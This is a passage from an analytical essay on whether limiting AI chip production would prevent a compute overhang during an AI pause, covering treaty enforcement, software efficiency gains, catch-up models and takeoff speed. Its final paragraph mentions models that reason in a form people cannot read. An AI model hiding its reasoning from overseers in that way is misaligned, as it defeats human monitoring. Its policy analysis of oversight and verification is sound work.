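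Countries outside a treaty could build their own fabs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up with today's frontier in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Their treaty would therefore deny outsiders chips and chipmaking machines and, if that failed, use sanctions and eventually disrupt AI projects directly. An outsider would struggle to replace ASML's machines quickly. But a country that can't buy chips has more reason to learn to make them, and a treaty meant to last for decades would give it time, which is much less of a problem for a two-year limit.

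China's participation would matter most. Knaan Harpaz argues that the country with the weaker chip industry should welcome a freeze, because it stops the gap from growing. But a freeze would also stop China from closing the gap, so Chinese leaders who expect to catch up might refuse. Taiwan poses a separate problem, because it has the most important fabs and Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement Taiwan has under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States.

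The objection that chip policy acts too slowly to matter has little force against a production limit, since a government can close a fab much faster than it can build one. It is a good argument against relying on new fabs to win an AI race. New fabs take years to plan and build, so subsidies for them will hardly change who has compute before 2028. If AI becomes dangerous before then, the subsidies will have come too late.

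### The risk of tyranny

Belrose's most serious objection to enforcement was the risk of tyranny, which she put at 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked. Manheim replied by comparing a pause with arms-control treaties. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, but neither arrangement produced a world government.

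But those treaties did not stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built outside their treaty would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they cannot accept failures like these. Besides inspecting hardware, governments under their draft would therefore interview AI researchers, protect and reward whistleblowers, and forbid some kinds of research. They admit that governments could abuse some of these measures, but they expect more danger without a treaty, because a handful of people might then control a superintelligence. That reply will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off, or that many competing developers would have it.

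A chip-production limit needs much less surveillance than the treaty as a whole, because inspectors would have to watch fabs and their suppliers but not what researchers write. It could also tolerate some cheating. If smugglers or secret fabs added 5 percent to the world's chip stock, the overhang would grow by only 0.02 orders of magnitude. But those same chips might be enough for a secret project to build superintelligence, which would defeat the treaty's purpose. Manheim's comparison is therefore more convincing for a limit meant only to keep the overhang small than for a worldwide ban that cannot fail even once. Stopping GPU production, his own example of an extreme measure, would be drastic for chipmakers but would intrude less on everyone else than the rules on research.

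### Amodei's short waits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He would instead slow AI down by making a company that develops a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which affect who gets them but don't limit how many chips fabs make.

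A production limit would add little to such a short wait. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the chip stock grows by about 16 percent in 60 days and 25 percent in 90. Freezing output at its current rate would still let the stock grow by 23 percent in 90 days, preventing only about a tenth of the increase. The wait would also allow training, so developers could use new chips as they arrived and would have no large backlog at the end.

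Short waits would also delay AI progress by only a few months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in an AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model of AI progress and found that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. The delay is short because companies would continue their research with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one they have to hold back.

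Lifland supports the waits but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Dean and colleagues including Lifland, describes a future in which such an agreement delays superintelligence until 2040. Larsen also took part in the 2023 debate. In a slowdown lasting many years, the number of chips fabs kept making would matter far more than it does over 90 days.

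## What a chip limit leaves: existing chips, better software and the restart

If governments halted AI chip production and everyone obeyed, the stock of chips would stop growing. But the chips already in data centres would stay there, researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of them, and the fabs would eventually restart. Critics of the reply can argue that, for any of these reasons, developers would still race ahead after a pause.

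### The chips that already exist

The roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do more than 10²⁸ FLOP in a week at full speed, about 600 times the compute that trained GPT-4. Nobody could gather every chip, but a company that owns a tenth of them and uses a fifth of its own for its largest training run could make that run five times larger by moving its other chips over. That is an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude, almost as much as two years of unrestricted production would add.

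But the company could make the same jump today without a pause. It doesn't, because its other chips are serving customers or running experiments. A pause makes the jump larger only if it stops developers from expanding their training runs to use more of the chips they already have, or if it limits training to well below the size of their current runs. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is that low. If the treaty collapsed, the largest legal run could grow more than ten-thousandfold without any new chips, although much of that growth would only return developers to run sizes they had already reached.

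In an online discussion, one commenter guessed that the world already had enough chips for AI far beyond human ability in most respects, and that stopping all CPU and GPU production would make such AI take only 1.3 to 3 times as long to arrive. If it was two years away, it would take between two and a half and six years. A participant in another discussion thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years on their own. Neither gave a calculation, and their estimates probably differ because they assume different amounts of progress from better software on a fixed stock of chips.

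Governments could supervise the existing chips and limit what their owners do with them. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, suggests requiring AI companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers during a temporary pause, which would leave none for training. Companies could still store up training data for later, and people could find more efficient ways to run models. A developer might also pay a customer to generate training data, so the group would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from customers.

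The group thinks auditors inside American companies could enforce such a rule. An international version would be harder, and without preparation each country might have to switch off most of its GPUs for a while. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes among its open research questions which chips to monitor during a halt and how to monitor them. Even perfect supervision would only stop developers from training during the pause, and the chips would still be there afterward.

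Old chips wear out, so under a full halt the stock would shrink, but slowly at first because most AI chips are new. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasts exactly five years, a two-year halt would remove only about 5 percent of the starting compute. A four-year halt would remove about 40 percent, and a five-year halt would remove all of it. Retirement therefore does little to reduce the overhang from a short pause.

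### Better software on the same chips

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers combine hardware and software in one measure, effective compute. They multiply the compute used for training by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the compute, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

The commenter who expected better algorithms to contribute a factor of 64 over a three-year pause assumed a fourfold gain each year. At that rate, software would add 1.2 orders of magnitude over two years, and unrestricted chip production would add 0.8. Halting chip production completely would therefore prevent only 0.8 of the combined 2 orders of magnitude. The fourfold rate is a guess, but unless the true rate is much lower, a chip limit would need to be combined with some limit on software.

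The latest evidence suggests that software is improving quickly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before it is trained to be an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, analyses these figures. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

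More compute also lowers loss, so this does not measure software progress alone. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and then move quickly to larger runs on chips it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but says other explanations have to be better than this one.

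If this account is right, OpenAI's recovery is a closer match for an AI overhang than anything Heninger found in other technologies. Progress on one kind of training stalled for two years, and then OpenAI caught up very quickly over a few months. The match is still imperfect, because the company kept improving its models by other means during the stall. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Under a chip limit, OpenAI would not have had the extra chips, but it would still have had the two years of research.

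*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on loss, and hold at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw drawbacks. One of them, according to Lorica, is that labs could spend the wait finding better training methods and come out of it with a backlog of them, regardless of the chip supply.

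The more this research depends on chips, the more a chip limit would slow it. Researchers must run experiments to learn which ideas work, and some methods help only in large models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed. On that assumption, if compute grew 2.5-fold a year for two years, research would end the period 2.5 times as fast as it began. If chip production halted instead, research speed would stay the same, and researchers would get through about 40 percent less work over the two years than if compute had grown. This estimate leaves out any help from better AI models.

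The effect might also come too late for a short pause. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after growth in compute did. A two-year chip limit could therefore end before it had much effect on software. Gan's formula doesn't include this delay, so the 40 percent is better read as an upper estimate for a pause of that length.

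### How quickly chip supply would return

Developers can use better algorithms as soon as a pause ends, but they have to wait for better chips to be manufactured. Suppose production stops for two years while engineers keep improving chip designs, so that performance per dollar still rises 49 percent a year. When the fabs restart, each dollar buys 2.2 times as much compute as before the halt. If spending resumes at its old level and grows at its old rate, the chip stock will grow a little more than fourfold in the first year, compared with 2.5-fold in a normal year.

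So the halt postpones part of the overhang from better chips instead of preventing it. But the extra compute arrives over many months, which gives people some time to test each new model before the next. A ban on chip research during the halt would bring growth in the first year back to 2.5-fold.

After a halt, fabs might restart AI chip production above or below its old level. Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that about 15 percent of fab capacity was making AI chips. At that share, fabs could in principle make six times as many by dropping their other products, and after a long halt AI companies might pay enough to make that worthwhile. But the specialised packaging and memory lines might have closed, and their staff might have found other work. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, found that a shortage of skilled people limits how fast chip manufacturing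 can grow over the next decade, though it still considered a significant expansion plausible. Freezing output at its current level would keep skilled staff in work, so supply could recover faster than after a full halt.

### A one-year pause worked through

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what happens when a lab stops improving its AI for a while but its compute keeps growing. In the model, each milestone in ability requires a fixed amount of accumulated research. The more compute the lab has when it resumes, the faster it completes that research.

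In the simplest case, research speed is proportional to compute, which grows 2.5-fold a year. Measured in suitable units, a lab that never pauses does 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 units of research in the first year and 6.25 − 1 = 5.25 in the first two years. A lab that pauses for the first year loses 1.5 units. It therefore reaches the one-year milestone when the lab that never pauses has done 3.0 units. That happens about 1.5 years after the pause began, when compute has grown fourfold. It reaches the two-year milestone at about 2.2 years, when compute has grown 7.75-fold.

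Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, which makes the catch-up somewhat slower. If governments freeze the chip supply during the pause and it then grows at its old rate, every milestone arrives a year late.

| Milestone due without a pause | Compute keeps growing, speed proportional to compute | Compute keeps growing, Gan's assumption | Supply frozen, then old growth |
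|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| After 2 years | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |

Freezing the chip supply restores the normal twelve months between the two milestones. Without a freeze, a one-year pause produces a modest speed-up: the first milestone comes only six to eight months after the restart, and the second about nine months later. After a five-year pause, the lab would get through a normal year's progress in six or seven weeks if compute really did grow 2.5-fold every year, as Gan assumes.

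The last column holds only if research stops during the pause. If people kept developing algorithms on the existing chips, the milestones would come sooner after the restart. Better chip designs would also bring them forward, as in the fourfold first year above.

### Whether catching up quickly is dangerous

Gan also finds that catching up quickly can make AI safer overall, which would undermine the case for a chip limit. Gan distinguishes the danger of running an AI, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The main scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project. In it, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way.

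A one-year pause at the start of those 18 months lowers the chance to about 70 percent, even if safety researchers learn nothing from it. The paused AI is still fairly weak, so running it for another year adds little danger. Afterwards the lab has more compute and spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the paused AI is already dangerous by then. If compute does not grow during the pause and researchers learn nothing, the pause only adds risk, so on these assumptions a chip freeze would do harm.

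But the model assumes that a given gain in ability is equally dangerous whether it takes a year or a week, and it leaves out any danger after AI surpasses the experts. Belrose feared an overhang because people would have less time to test and correct each system. If doubling the speed of progress made each month four times as dangerous, the same gain would take half the time but be twice as dangerous in total. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if danger rose more than in proportion to speed. Belrose's reason for fearing an overhang is therefore also a reason to reject this result. If the result is right, there is little need for a chip limit.

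Growing compute could also help safety research. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that had paused for a year could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest to study safety. A chip freeze would take away that spare compute. However, a government would have to hold the lab to its old pace after the restart, when the lab could go much faster. Chip limits appeal mainly to people who doubt that governments would do this.

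### Warnings about unused compute

The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute not being used to improve AI, which might cause "a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". It worries less about the overhang from a pause by the United States alone, because it thinks such a pause could last only about a year before China caught up.

Gan also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Bostrom means a backlog of chips, algorithms or both, which could make progress after the pause riskier than steady progress would have been. One supporter of a pause replied online that this would be a failed pause, since a successful one would prevent further progress in compute and algorithms. That may be right, but it implies that a limit on training alone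 is not enough.

The AI Futures Project's own plan in *AI 2040* nevertheless lets compute grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) calculates that the world's compute would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the agreement held software back. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes a takeoff driven by better software about five times faster. At that rate, the takeoff would be 25 times faster if the agreement broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. After the two-year pause worked through earlier, a takeoff would be about 3.6 times faster with no chip limit and about twice as fast with a freeze on chip output. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last a little over three months without the limit and about six months with the freeze.

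*AI 2040* relies on a threat to deal with this. The United States and China would each put their data centres where the other could destroy them if it detected cheating. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. The attacking government would also have to destroy the cheater's fabs and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and it would expect to lose its own in return.

More compute also makes cheating quicker. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), gives the example of a country six months behind the leader when both agree to stop. At first it would need a year of secret work to catch up, but after two years of growth in compute it would need less than six months. By about month 19, the inspections needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for them. The numbers are illustrative, but a chip limit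 would remove the cause of the problem, because neither country would be gaining compute.

Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on building chips and fabs and improving AI slowly through software. If this went badly, governments could allow more chips later, whereas it would be very hard to make companies give up thousands of data centres they had already built. The main drawback is that developers short of compute might turn to smaller models that reason in a form people cannot read, when with more chips they could run large models that reason in plain language. Software also leaks more easily than chips, so secret projects could copy more of the progress.
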